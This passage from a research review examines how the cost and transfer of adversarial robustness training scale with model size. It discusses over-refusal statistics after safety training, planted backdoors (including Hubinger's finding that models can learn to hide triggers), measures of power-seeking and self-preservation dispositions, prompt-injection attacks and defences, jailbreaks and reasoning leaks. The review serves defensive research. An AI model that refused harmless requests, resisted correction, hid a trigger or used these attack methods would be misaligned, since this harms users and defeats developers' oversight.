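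The spam result held up under several changes to the analysis. Targets of 5% and 20% gave exponents of 0.58 and 0.47, and weaker test attacks gave 0.50. Leaving out any one model size gave exponents between 0.55 and 0.66. Individual runs typically differed from the fitted line by a factor of 1.8, so the trend is much more certain than the estimate for any one size.

A bigger problem is that the training recipe changed with size. The small models trained for more rounds, against attacks that grew stronger more slowly. If the small models learned little from the weak early attacks, they needed more rounds than they would have on the large models' schedule. That would overstate the computation they need and lower the exponent, which Canale considers plausible. The bias may be modest, though, because weak attacks also take less computation to find. An 8-iteration search takes about an eighth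 as much computation as a 64-iteration one.

The four smallest models all trained for the same number of rounds, and their exponent is 0.25. That is further from 1, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87 and the models span only a 16-fold range of sizes. Rerunning the experiment with one schedule for every size would be a better test.

### Correcting Qwen models with one recipe

Canale did use one recipe in a second preregistered study, which he calls a pilot. He started from the seven pretrained Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added weights on each while leaving the original weights frozen. He tried to correct three kinds of unwanted answer to two-choice questions:

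- Sycophancy means agreeing with an opinion that the user has just stated. The target was to agree no more than 55% of the time.
- Truthfulness was measured by false answers on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions. The target was 10% or less.
- Risky stated dispositions include wanting power, wealth or self-preservation. One question offers the model a small country to run, and the safe answer is to decline. The target was 5% or less.

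None of these tests involves an attacker. Canale also tried jailbreaks during development but dropped them before registering the study. The pilot therefore measures the cost of correcting a model's behavior in general, which may differ from the cost of making it resist attack.

The training required was the number of examples a model needed to meet the target at two tests in a row, converted into computation. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also had to stay within two points of where it began. The intervals below are the widened ones Canale used for his verdicts. The last two columns show a replication on Qwen3, a newer model family, from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters.

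| Correction | Qwen2.5 exponent | Interval | Qwen3 exponent | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | −0.53 | −1.33 to 0.00 |
| Dispositions | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.30 | −0.43 to 0.82 |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Not run | |

On Qwen2.5, correcting false answers took about the same total computation at every size, although the largest model was 144 times bigger than the smallest. The computation needed to correct dispositions grew, but much more slowly than model size. For sycophancy, it is unclear from the data whether the computation grew more slowly than model size, at the same rate, or faster.

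Chance caused part of the trouble with sycophancy. The single registered run at 72 billion parameters needed between 2,048 and 4,096 examples. After seeing this, Canale added two runs with different random seeds, and each needed only 128 to 256, so the seed alone changed the number needed at least eightfold. With all three runs, the exponent is 0.83, and the interval still includes 1. The 2,000 test items also came from only 55 questions, so different questions could have given a noticeably different exponent.

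The threshold for Qwen2.5 may also be a little below 1. Howe and colleagues estimate that the smallest model was trained on 18 trillion tokens and the larger ones on 10.5 trillion, which would mean that pretraining compute grew roughly as N^0.89 between the smallest model and the largest. Dispositions would still take a shrinking share of pretraining compute, but the share for sycophancy might not shrink.

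The replication used the same code, data and rules, and both results met the criteria that Canale had set in advance. But the result for dispositions depends on the smallest Qwen3 model, which never met the target because it lost too much general knowledge during training. The analysis counts that failure as a high cost for a small model, which lowers the exponent. Without this model, the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20. The smallest Qwen2.5 model had the same problem and met the target in only one of its six truthfulness and disposition runs.

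These failures suggest that very small models are hard to correct without damaging them, but they provide little evidence about how large models differ from very large ones.

### Why the exponent may rise

The exponent seems to rise with model size. Canale refitted the Qwen2.5 data without the smaller models, then fitted a curve to estimate the slope at the largest sizes.

| Models included | Truthfulness | Dispositions |
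|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 72 billion parameters | −0.05 | 0.48 |
| 3 to 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| 7 to 72 billion | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Slope at 72 billion, from the curve | 1.15 | 0.99 |

He did not preregister these fits, and their margins of error are wide. The slope for dispositions at 72 billion parameters could be anywhere from 0.63 to 1.33, and the one for truthfulness from 0.04 to 2.34. Still, most of the advantage of size came from the smaller models. For the largest models, the cost may be growing about as fast as model size.

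Canale proves that the exponent should rise with model size if the total cost is a sum of costs that grow at different rates. Suppose that one kind of mistake costs 10 units to fix in a small model and its cost grows as N^0.2, while another costs 1 unit and its cost grows as N. Fixing both costs 11 units. In a model 100 times larger, the two cost about 25 and 100 units, so the total rises about 11-fold and the exponent over that range is 0.53. Over the next hundredfold increase, the total rises about 80-fold and the exponent is 0.95. The exponent rises because the faster-growing cost is a small part of the total at first and most of it later.

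An exponent also cannot stay below 1 indefinitely, because the number of training examples would have to keep falling as models grow, and no model can train on fewer than one example. Once the number stops falling, the cost grows in proportion to model size.

Extrapolating from these studies to the largest current models is therefore risky. It is also unclear what N would be for them, because many recent open models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their total and active parameter counts can differ by a factor of ten or more.

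### Starting closer and learning faster

A model can reach a target with little training because it learns quickly or because it started close to the target. Before any correction, the smallest Qwen2.5 model gave false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%. To reach a target of 10%, the smallest model had to improve by 43 percentage points and the largest by two.

To allow for this, Canale set each model a new target of half its own starting rate. The truthfulness exponent rose from 0.09 to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. (The 0.09 differs from the −0.05 above because he had to read the costs slightly differently for this comparison.) Much of the larger models' apparent advantage on truthfulness therefore came from their head start. On Qwen3, however, truthfulness still passed his test with the new target.

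Halving the error rate is not a neutral target either. The table shows how much each model must reduce its odds of a false answer to reach that target.

| | Smallest Qwen2.5 model | Largest Qwen2.5 model |
|---|---|---|
| False answers before training | 53% | 12% |
| Cut in the odds needed to reach 10% | 10-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Cut in the odds needed to halve the rate | 3.1-fold | 2.1-fold |

The largest model still has the easier task when measured by odds, but its remaining mistakes are probably its most stubborn, so each may take more training to fix. No single target can fully separate a model's head start from how fast it learns.

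Dispositions give cleaner evidence, since models of every size started out giving risky answers between 37% and 48% of the time. The exponent hardly changed with the new target, falling from 0.48 to 0.44. Larger models had no meaningful head start and still needed fewer examples, so they seem to have learned faster, at least over the whole range of sizes.

Sycophancy shows the reverse starting pattern. Before corrective training, models agreed with the user 61% of the time at the smallest size and 96% at the largest, so larger models had more sycophancy to correct. Even so, the amount of training needed to correct it grew roughly in proportion to model size or a little more slowly.

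The same distinction applies to adversarial training. If each round divides the attacker's odds of success by k, then

rounds needed = ln(starting odds ÷ target odds) ÷ ln k

In the earlier invented example, where k was 3 for both models, the small model needed four rounds and the large one needed two. If the large model has ten times as many parameters, its training takes five times as much compute, and α is 0.70 purely because of its head start. Howe and colleagues found that Pythia models of all sizes improved at similar rates, so the α of 0.60 on spam is probably also due in part to larger models' head start.

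Word length is an exception because the larger untrained models had no head start on this task. If a head start were the larger models' only advantage, the exponent here should be about 1. Canale's estimate is 0.49, with a 95% interval that reaches only 0.78. Either larger models learned faster on this task, or the changing recipe made it look as if they did.

A developer planning a budget doesn't need to know why a large model is cheap to make robust. But the low cost has to come from faster learning to support the claim that capability raises the payoff from robustness training.

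### Costs that the exponents leave out

The pilot counted only the computation used for training. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, testing took between 45% and 71% of the computing time. The computation needed to run a fixed set of test questions grows in proportion to model size, so including testing would probably push the exponents toward 1. The pilot also left out the resources needed to find the failures to correct. The Pythia estimates include an automated search for attacks, but a developer may also pay people to look for weaknesses, and nobody has measured how that cost grows with model size.

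Training can also reduce a model's general ability. Canale's review cites a 2022 study by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, who trained models with human feedback, using people's preferences between answers. The training lowered some test scores for models below about 10 billion parameters but raised them for models of 13 billion and 52 billion. This fits the pilot, where only the smallest model lost ability while being corrected.

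Robustness training may also make models refuse more harmless requests. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters after training on the same number of safety examples. The attack success rates below are averages over plain harmful requests and two jailbreak methods.

| Safety training data | Attack success, 7B | Attack success, 32B | Harmless requests refused, 7B | Harmless requests refused, 32B |
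|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1, 1,000 examples | 18.7% | 19.3% | 34.0% | 12.4% |
| RealSafe, 15,000 examples | 3.3% | 5.3% | 36.0% | 16.0% |
| The paper's own, 1,000 examples | 6.7% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 7.3% |

The same number of examples produced about the same resistance at both sizes, but the 32-billion-parameter model took about 4.6 times as much computation, which would put the exponent near 1. This is weak evidence because it covers only two sizes and doesn't account for how vulnerable each model was before training. The individual rates all differ by multiples of two percentage points, which suggests that each attack was tested on about 50 requests. The gaps between the sizes would then amount to one to five answers.

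The larger model's advantage is clearer in refusals. With two of the three datasets, it resisted attacks about as well as the smaller one while refusing fewer than half as many harmless requests. If the safety target had also capped these refusals at, say, 20%, only the larger model would have met it with those datasets. Canale's pilot set no such limit because its two-choice questions gave the models no way to refuse.

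Size does not reliably prevent excessive refusal, though. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) trained models to prefer safe answers over unsafe ones, using increasing numbers of examples. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B was the safest model in the study, but with close to 4,000 examples it refused over 20% of the requests in two tests for excessive refusal. Qwen-2.5-72B, which is almost the same size, had a stable refusal rate even after 100,000 examples.

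## Transfer of trained resistance to new attacks

Canale's cost estimates for Pythia cover models trained against one attack and then tested on a longer run of the same attack. Outside the laboratory, a defender seldom knows which attack will come next, so the value of robustness training depends on transfer, the carry-over of training to new cases. Psychologists call it near transfer when the new cases closely resemble the old ones and far transfer when they don't.

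### Measuring the distance

In 2002, the psychologists Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci tried to define these terms precisely in *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?* Researchers had disagreed for a century about whether far transfer happens, partly because they meant different things by "far". Barnett and Ceci separate what people learn from the context in which they use it. Content covers how general the skill is, whether training should improve speed, accuracy or approach, and how much people must remember without a prompt. Context has six dimensions, and a new case can be near on one and far on another. The invented examples below apply these six dimensions to a course on phishing emails.

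| Dimension | Nearer case | Farther case |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge domain | Another fake password alert | A forged supplier invoice |
| Physical context | The same office | A phone on a train |
| Time | Later that day | A year later |
| Functional context | Another exercise | A real attack on a busy morning |
| Social context | Deciding alone | Deciding in a meeting |
| Modality | Another email | A faked voice on the phone |

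Time has little effect on a language model's trained resistance, because the model's weights stay fixed until someone trains it again. The kind of attack and its modality matter as much for models as they do for people.

### What carries over in people

Trainees in lie-detection studies usually learn general cues and then judge strangers, so the small average gain already shows how well training transfers to new liars. If Levine is right that the signs of lying vary from liar to liar, the gain is small because the cues transfer poorly. Learning one part of a task can also fail to improve performance on the whole task. Stanley and Webster's older trainees got better at sorting verbal cues but not at detecting lies.

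There is less evidence on whether training on one type of lie helps people detect another. Driskell's comparison of types of lie apparently drew on separate studies, so it is weak evidence of how one group of trainees would do on several types. Most experiments also film liars who have little to lose, whereas police and customs officers question people who could go to prison. Few experiments have tested the same trainees in several situations, or long after the course.

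The phishing trial at UC San Diego Health mainly tested transfer to unfamiliar lures, because it used ten different emails and employees who saw a training page after one of them later received others. The benefit was small even though conditions were similar in most other respects, since employees were reading the same kind of message in the same inbox.

The benefits of training also fade. The forensic accounting course still had an effect after seven months, but a single short lesson on investment fraud had lost its effect by six months unless people got a reminder.

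Such modest results are normal for other kinds of training. In *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (2019), Sala, Gobet and colleagues pooled earlier meta-analyses of memory exercises, video games, chess and music lessons. Memory exercises improved performance on other memory tasks. Gains in more distant skills, such as reasoning, were small at best and vanished once the researchers accounted for placebo effects and publication bias.

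### Moving the attack away from the training

Language models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can train a model on one attack, change one feature of that attack and test the model again. Howe and colleagues did this with Pythia and Qwen2.5 classifiers. They trained most of the models against GCG, which adds gibberish to the end of a text. The table lists the tests roughly in order of their distance from the training attack.

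| Attack in training | Attack in the test | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, up to 64 iterations | GCG, 128 iterations | Resistance carries over | Resistance carries over |
| GCG | BEAST, a weaker attack | Resistance carries over | Carries over to the same degree |
| Random tokens | GCG | Attack success falls from above 95% to below 75% | Smaller benefit |
| GCG at the end of the text | GCG nine tenths of the way through | Slow improvement, or a plateau | Most of the resistance carries over |
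| GCG at the end of the text | GCG at the start | No reliable carry-over | No reliable carry-over |

BEAST also adds text to the end of the prompt. It builds a 25-token string one token at a time, keeping the seven most promising versions at each step, and doesn't need the model's internal calculations. Models that resisted GCG better after training also resisted BEAST better, and model size didn't affect how much of that resistance carried over.

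Small models benefited more than large ones from training on a weak attack when tested on a strong one. The weak attack tries random tokens at the end of the text until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models classify texts by simple rules, so seeing odd endings during training is enough to help them. The larger models already resisted many attacks and needed training against stronger ones to improve further.

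The small models improved considerably when measured by odds. The success rate of attacks on them fell from 95% to 75%, which cut the odds of a successful attack from 19:1 to 3:1, a factor of about six. For a larger model that started at 50%, the rate would have to fall to about 14% to match that. The small models gained the most, but they were still far from safe, since about three in four attacks on them succeeded.

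More training on the weak attack did not make up for its weakness, at least in the amounts tried. Canale applied his target of 10% attack success to the same experiments. After training on random tokens, no saved copy of any model met the target against GCG on any of the four tasks. The lowest attack success was between 15% and 35%. Because no run succeeded, he could not estimate a cost exponent for this recipe. When the models trained on GCG itself, every run on the main task met the target.

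Model size helped most when the attack stayed the same but the gibberish was inserted 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end. Large models kept most of the resistance they had learned. Small ones improved more slowly with further training, and some stopped improving. One possible reason is that a model can resist an attack at the end of a text by learning to discount whatever comes last, which fails when a few genuine sentences follow the gibberish. Larger models may have learned a broader rule, such as ignoring nonsense wherever it appears, but the experiments don't test this.

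How large a model must be to resist the moved attack depends on the task, so "large" in the table means large enough for the task. On spam, even the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, resisted the attack, as did Pythia models of about that size. On the harder task of picking the more harmless of two conversations, the same Qwen2.5 model did not resist it.

No model reliably resisted the attack when the gibberish was at the very start. This finding is weaker than the others because Howe and colleagues ran the test with only one random seed. Attacks at the start take a lot of compute because a language model can reuse its calculations only for text that comes before a change. Howe and colleagues suggest that transfer to new attacks may improve with scale, in which case a model with more than 11.6 billion parameters might resist this one. But every size they tested failed,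 so the results show no trend that would support this.

### Known and unknown triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. An attacker who can tamper with training could plant one and activate it later. Canale planted a harmless backdoor in five Qwen2.5 chat models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, so that they answered any prompt containing the trigger with a fixed hostile phrase. He then trained the models on ordinary prompts with normal answers, to see how many examples it took until the models gave the phrase on only 10% of triggered prompts.

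He compared a defender who knew the trigger and put it in half of the training prompts with one who did not know it, so that no training prompt contained it.

| | Defender knows the trigger | Defender doesn't know the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples needed | 128 to 256 | More than 4,096 at four of the five sizes |
| Models that met the target | All five | Only the 3-billion-parameter model |

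The uninformed defender used at least 16 times as many examples and usually failed. After training, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters still gave the hostile phrase on most triggered prompts. This is probably because a model with a backdoor already answers ordinary prompts normally, so training on those prompts leaves little to correct.

Greater capability did not consistently help defenders, whether or not they knew the trigger. When the trigger was known, models of every size needed about the same number of examples, so computation grew roughly in proportion to model size (estimated exponent 1.01, with a very wide interval of −0.15 to 2.17). When the trigger was unknown, the only success was with a mid-sized model.

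Canale warns against reading too much into the failures. He planted each backdoor in a small set of added weights and then froze them, so safety training could counteract the backdoor but not edit it. He also used only one trigger. But he cites earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, which found that backdoors survived safety training best in the largest models and that adversarial training could teach a model to hide its trigger.

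Training sometimes carried over between visible faults. In the same study, models trained to give fewer false answers also chose risky dispositions, such as seeking power, 16 percentage points less often on average. Models trained on dispositions gave false answers 14 points less often. Training against sycophancy changed the other two rates by only −2 and 0 points.

The difference makes sense because the sycophancy correction taught the model to give the same answer it would have given if the user had stated no opinion, which leaves a false belief untouched. The gains on the other two faults may partly reflect the shared format, since all the questions offered two choices and Canale did not test free-form answers. He reports transfer only as an average over model sizes from a single seed, so we can't tell from his results whether larger models transferred more.

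### Simple injections and adaptive attackers

AI agents read emails and web pages and act on them, so they need to resist prompt injections that nobody has written yet. A common defense puts untrusted material in a separately labeled part of the input and trains the model to ignore instructions there. Meta-SecAlign, a leading defense of this kind, uses simple simulated attacks. Its developers paste an unrelated instruction at the start or end of the data that accompanies a request, then train the model to prefer answering the request over answering the pasted instruction.

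*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested this training on Qwen3.6-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model. The training cut the success rate of fixed, prewritten injections from 98.9% to 2.9%. PISmith, an attack that trains a second language model to write injections tailored to the target, still succeeded 94.0% of the time, down from 98.1%. The odds of success therefore fell about 3,000-fold for the fixed injections and about threefold for the adaptive ones.

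To train on stronger attacks, Chen and colleagues had one language model write eight versions of each injection and another score how well each version worked on the model in training. The best version became the starting point for the next eight. After 30 rounds, or 240 attempts, the model trained on the strongest injection found. They ran this search while training Llama-3.1-8B, then reused the injections to train the larger Qwen model.

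They also changed what the training preserves. Preference training normally keeps a model close to its original behavior so that it doesn't lose general skills. The trouble is that the original model obeys injections. If π is the model in training and π₀ the original one, the two versions keep these answers close together:

- Standard: π(answer | input with injection) and π₀(answer | input with injection)
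- SecPO: π(answer | input with injection) and π₀(answer | same input without the injection)

The table gives the average success rate of three adaptive attacks not used in training, calculated from the published rates. Two search for a working injection in up to 800 attempts per request, and the third is PISmith with ten attempts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% |
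| Simple injections | 89.6% | 92.6% |
| Optimized injections | 28.2% | 38.0% |
| Optimized injections and the SecPO objective | 10.5% | 9.2% |

Stronger practice attacks accounted for most of the improvement in percentage points, and the new objective cut what remained by about two thirds or more. Performance on ordinary tasks hardly changed, and the models did not become safer by ignoring all the data they read.

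Resistance also carried over to settings unlike the training examples, which were single requests without tools. On 80 AgentDojo tasks, where an agent uses tools such as email and an attacker gets 800 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the new Qwen model and 78.8% against the Meta-SecAlign version. On 1,838 cases from another agent benchmark, DTaP-Bench, the rates were 7.6% and 45.9%. Although the new model was trained only on text, it also resisted instructions written onto images in all of up to 1,600 attempts on each of three goals. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded between 77% and 100% of the time on the same goals.

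In Barnett and Ceci's terms, that changes the modality as well as the task. However, all these tests label the untrusted material as untrusted, so a model that has learned not to obey anything under that label can apply the rule to a web page or picture it has never seen. Chen and colleagues assume such labels and don't claim protection where an agent must work out for itself whom to trust.

The attacks that still succeed often use untrusted text, such as a project's setup notes, to present the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful attacks on DTaP-Bench, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might notice nothing wrong.

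### Can simple practice attacks be enough?

In *SecOPD*, Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B almost entirely on simple pasted instructions. Their results seem to show that practice on strong attacks is unnecessary, but they also changed the feedback. The model being trained answers an input that contains an injection. The original model then reads the same input without the injection and rates how likely each word of that answer is. Words that serve the user's request score well, while words that only make sense as following the injection score badly. Most earlier methods judge the whole answer at once, which is less informative when an answer does both tasks.

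PISmith succeeded against this model 9.0% of the time, compared with 94.0% against Meta-SecAlign. The model's advantage was slight on fixed attacks in AgentDojo, which succeeded 4.7% of the time, compared with 5.5% against Meta-SecAlign.

The resistance was much narrower than the 9.0% attack success rate would lead one to expect. Chen and colleagues attacked a model trained by the same method with one of their 800-attempt searches, which succeeded 86.7% of the time. The 9.0% was measured after only ten attempts, which could explain much of the gap. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 9% success rate after ten attempts would rise to more than 99% after 800. Real attempts are not independent, since some requests are easier to attack than others, but a low success rate after ten attempts is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who can make hundreds.

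Training on the optimized injections instead of the simple ones, with the same method, cut the search attack's success from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%. A better training signal makes weak examples more effective, but strong examples still add a great deal. All these figures come from two papers that share three authors, and outside attackers may do better. The two teams' measurements also differ, with Peng and colleagues reporting a 28.9% success rate for fixed injections against their Meta-SecAlign version of Qwen3.6-27B, ten times the rate that Chen and colleagues found.

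### Where capability helps

Trained resistance transfers best, in both people and models, when the new attack contains a cue that the training taught them to use. For a model, this can be gibberish at the end of a text, a known trigger or a label on untrusted data. When new attacks closely resemble those used in training, models gain much more from the training than people do. A few rounds of adversarial training can stop most such attacks, whereas a phishing lesson prevents only a few clicks. But models can also fail after a change that would hardly trouble a person. For example, someone who has learned to ignore nonsense at the bottom of an email would presumably ignore it at the top.

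In Howe and colleagues' experiments, greater capability helps resistance transfer mainly when the new attack differs moderately from the one used in training. Small and large models transfer resistance equally well to a weaker attack of the same sort, so size adds nothing there beyond any initial advantage. When the attack moves a little way into the text, large models keep resistance that small ones lose, but this advantage disappears when the attack is at the start of the text. In Canale's experiment, size also gave no dependable help against an unknown trigger. The range of attacks for which size helps depends on the difficulty of the task. For example, the half-billion-parameter model coped with spam but not with the harder judgment about harmlessness.

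With the same models and the same training, greater capability can raise the payoff from robustness training against one test attack but not another. An evaluation that uses only the training attack could miss an advantage that large models have against slightly different attacks.

The only evidence on ability and transfer in people concerns transfer over time. In the investment-fraud trial, Burke and colleagues tested everyone six months after the first lesson, and the abler participants had gained more. But the researchers did not vary how closely the test frauds resembled the ones in the lesson, so the trial can't show whether abler people also recognize less familiar frauds.

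Chen and colleagues trained models of two sizes to resist prompt injection, but their results don't settle whether capability helps. The two models ended up almost equally robust, but they come from different families, and the optimized injections targeted the smaller one. When trained on those injections with the older objective, the larger model was more vulnerable than the smaller one to both search attacks (61% versus 29% attack success, and 47% versus 32%) but less vulnerable to PISmith (7% versus 24%). For each model, changing the practice attacks made a far larger difference than the gap between the two models.

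## Reasoning at run time and its dependence on earlier training

Adversarial training prepares a model before anyone uses it, so it protects poorly against attacks the developer didn't foresee. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can also resist attacks while handling a request. The developer can let it write more steps when an input looks suspicious, whatever kind of attack the input contains. Longer reasoning improves performance on most tasks, so it also raises a model's capability without changing its weights.

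### Checking an input against the instructions

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) told models to ignore any text between two tags and solve the arithmetic problem that followed. An attacker filled the tagged space with solved problems that all had the answer 42. In one example, the model started to reason toward 42, returned to the instruction to ignore the tagged text, and then worked out the right answer, 3,498.

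A model that answers at once has no chance to recover from an early misleading signal. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models that reason in a few compressed internal states were generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks than models that reason in written steps. One possible reason is that written steps give a model more chances to reconsider.

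According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model needs four things to resist an attack by reasoning at run time. It must be able to tell the parts of its input apart, such as a user's request and the text of a web page. There must be a rule about what to allow, the model must know the rule, and it must be able to apply the rule to inputs unlike those it trained on. Longer reasoning helps only with applying the rule. The rest has to come from earlier training or the developer's instructions.

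### OpenAI's first results

Zaremba and colleagues at OpenAI tested two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which had ordinary safety training but no adversarial training for these tasks. On the arithmetic problems, longer attacks succeeded more often, but the success rate for attacks of any given length fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer. With more reasoning, instructions hidden in web pages also stopped working in most settings.

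More reasoning sometimes helped the attacker at first. When the attacker wanted the model to output the correct answer multiplied by seven, a model that reasoned very little often failed to do so, so attack success rose with a little more reasoning and fell only with still more.

Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so protection didn't grow steadily with more reasoning. Each average comes from only 20 successful prompts.

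Reasoning helped much less when the rules were ambiguous. An automated attacker could reword a harmful request until it looked innocent, and it usually succeeded within a few attempts no matter how long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues argue that some answers to the reworded requests no longer broke the rules, so the automated judge may have overcounted the failures.

Long reasoning can also be unproductive. At every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in a typical case. Attackers can try to make a model reason less, which worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

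Images were another exception. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images on pictures that other researchers had subtly altered to fool Google's Bard chatbot. With the most reasoning, the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39%.

### The rich-get-richer hypothesis

McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, suggest that reasoning can't make up for a model's misreading of an image. They had several models describe an altered photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, and asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to classify the image from each description. LLaVA-v1.5, an ordinary image model, described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" whether it reasoned briefly or at length. A model with extensive adversarial training described a black bird, possibly a duck. From that description, Claude chose the wrong bird after brief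 reasoning and the right one after longer reasoning.

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation at run time helps more when the parts of an attacked input are closer to what the model saw in training. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most, which the researchers call a rich-get-richer effect.

Three models of the LLaVA design differed in how much adversarial training they had. LLaVA-v1.5 had none, FARE had a light version applied only to the component that converts images into numbers, and Delta2 had adversarial training throughout. On one test of questions about attacked images, they scored 0%, 23% and 61%, respectively.

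In the first experiment, the researchers showed each model a picture of baseball players with an insulting refusal printed on it. An attacker with full access to the model then adjusted the pixels to make the model repeat the printed words. Some prompts included a security instruction to describe only the non-text parts of the image.

The researchers measured resistance by the attacker's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the attacker's words. A higher loss means the model is less likely to produce them. A loss of 6.4 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 600, and a loss of 2.9 to about 1 in 18. The table shows the loss after 100 rounds of adjustment.

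| Model | Earlier adversarial training | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 6.4 | 2.9 |
| FARE | Light | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Delta2 | Extensive | 13.5 | 21.2 |

The instruction made the untrained model easier to attack and the most trained model harder to attack. After 300 rounds, the attack on the untrained model succeeded when the prompt contained the instruction, and FARE's gain had almost disappeared.

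Without the instruction, Delta2 already gave the attacker's words a probability below 1 in 700,000, so the large gain in loss shown in the table prevented almost no successful attacks. The instruction had little effect on any of the three models unless the researchers had started the model's reply with a correct description of the picture.

A second experiment gives better evidence because it counts the rounds that an attacker needs to succeed. The models had to name the shape, color or texture of an object. The prompt told them to trust a written description over the image, and the researchers repeated a correct description up to five times as a crude way to spend more computation. Against a strong attack, the averages were:

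| Model | Rounds needed without the text | Rounds needed with five repeats | Increase | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| FARE | 6.7 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Delta2 | 25.4 | 63.2 | 37.8 | 2.5 |

The model with the most training gained the most by both measures. FARE also benefited clearly against a weaker attack that was closer to those it had trained on, with 27.2 rounds needed instead of 18.8. But the description revealed the answer, which a defender could rarely do.

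The third experiment used step-by-step reasoning on the images altered to fool Bard. The models chose a label for each image from 30 options.

| Model | Accuracy when answering at once | Accuracy with reasoning | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 38.0% | 44.5% | 6.5 |
| FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% | 9.5 |
| Delta2 | 62.0% | 73.0% | 11.0 |

McDonald and colleagues emphasize that only the two adversarially trained models improved significantly at the 1% level. This doesn't show that they improved more than the model without adversarial training. The largest and smallest gains differ by only nine of the 200 images, which could easily be chance.

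McDonald and colleagues also tested a 20-billion-parameter model built for long reasoning. Thousands of words of reasoning per image helped it significantly only after its image component had been adversarially trained. However, some of the more heavily trained versions gained little from reasoning, and the researchers suspect that training had already provided most of the possible benefit. Training may therefore make run-time reasoning useful in some cases and replace it in others.

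### Whether model size explains the effect

To check whether size could produce the same benefit, McDonald and colleagues tested two much larger models without adversarial training. Reasoning raised accuracy on the altered images from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision (90 billion parameters) and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion). Both models gained more on the unaltered versions, by 5 and 10.5 points respectively.

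The researchers conclude that model scale does not explain their results. The experiment suggests that size can't substitute for adversarial training on these images. But they did not give a large and a small model the same adversarial training, so they can't say whether the larger one would then have gained more from reasoning.

### When attackers can see the reasoning

OpenAI hides the full reasoning of its models from users, but users can read the reasoning of many open models. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested 12 open reasoning models, most with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They forced each model to reason for a set length, from 100 to 16,000 tokens.

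Longer reasoning generally improved robustness, as measured by the final answer. QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of injected instructions with the shortest reasoning and about 75% with the longest. It also became better at keeping a secret key that it was told to protect. Longer reasoning made little difference to how harmful requests were handled, as in OpenAI's experiments.

The trend reversed when Wu and colleagues counted a failure whenever the reasoning itself contained the forbidden content. By this measure, R1-Qwen-14B's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning grew longer. If every token has at least a probability p of introducing forbidden content, the chance that a chain of L tokens does so at least once is at least 1 − (1 − p)^L. For an illustrative p of 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000.

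How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. Wu and colleagues note that a prompt injection usually aims to change the final output, so an injected instruction that appears only in the reasoning may do no harm. The model might mention it to reject it. But a secret key is leaked as soon as it appears in visible reasoning, and dangerous instructions can be as useful to an attacker there as in the answer.

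Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if the model can use tools while it reasons. Wu and colleagues simulated this by letting models write tool calls in their reasoning. A Phi-4 reasoning model's robustness to injected calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also extract hidden reasoning. In a public competition, they did so at least ten times against both o1-preview and o1-mini, in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

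### Tests on newer reasoning models

Later results are mixed, especially for jailbreaks. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off on 2,000 harmful requests.

| Qwen3 model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 35.4% | 41.4% |
| 14 billion | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| 32 billion | 30.9% | 41.5% |

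*The Cost of Thinking* (2025) found that almost every model tested was easier to jailbreak in its reasoning mode. The largest model was the safest without reasoning, but its safety fell the most when it reasoned. Some models gave harmful answers even when they recognized that the request was harmful.

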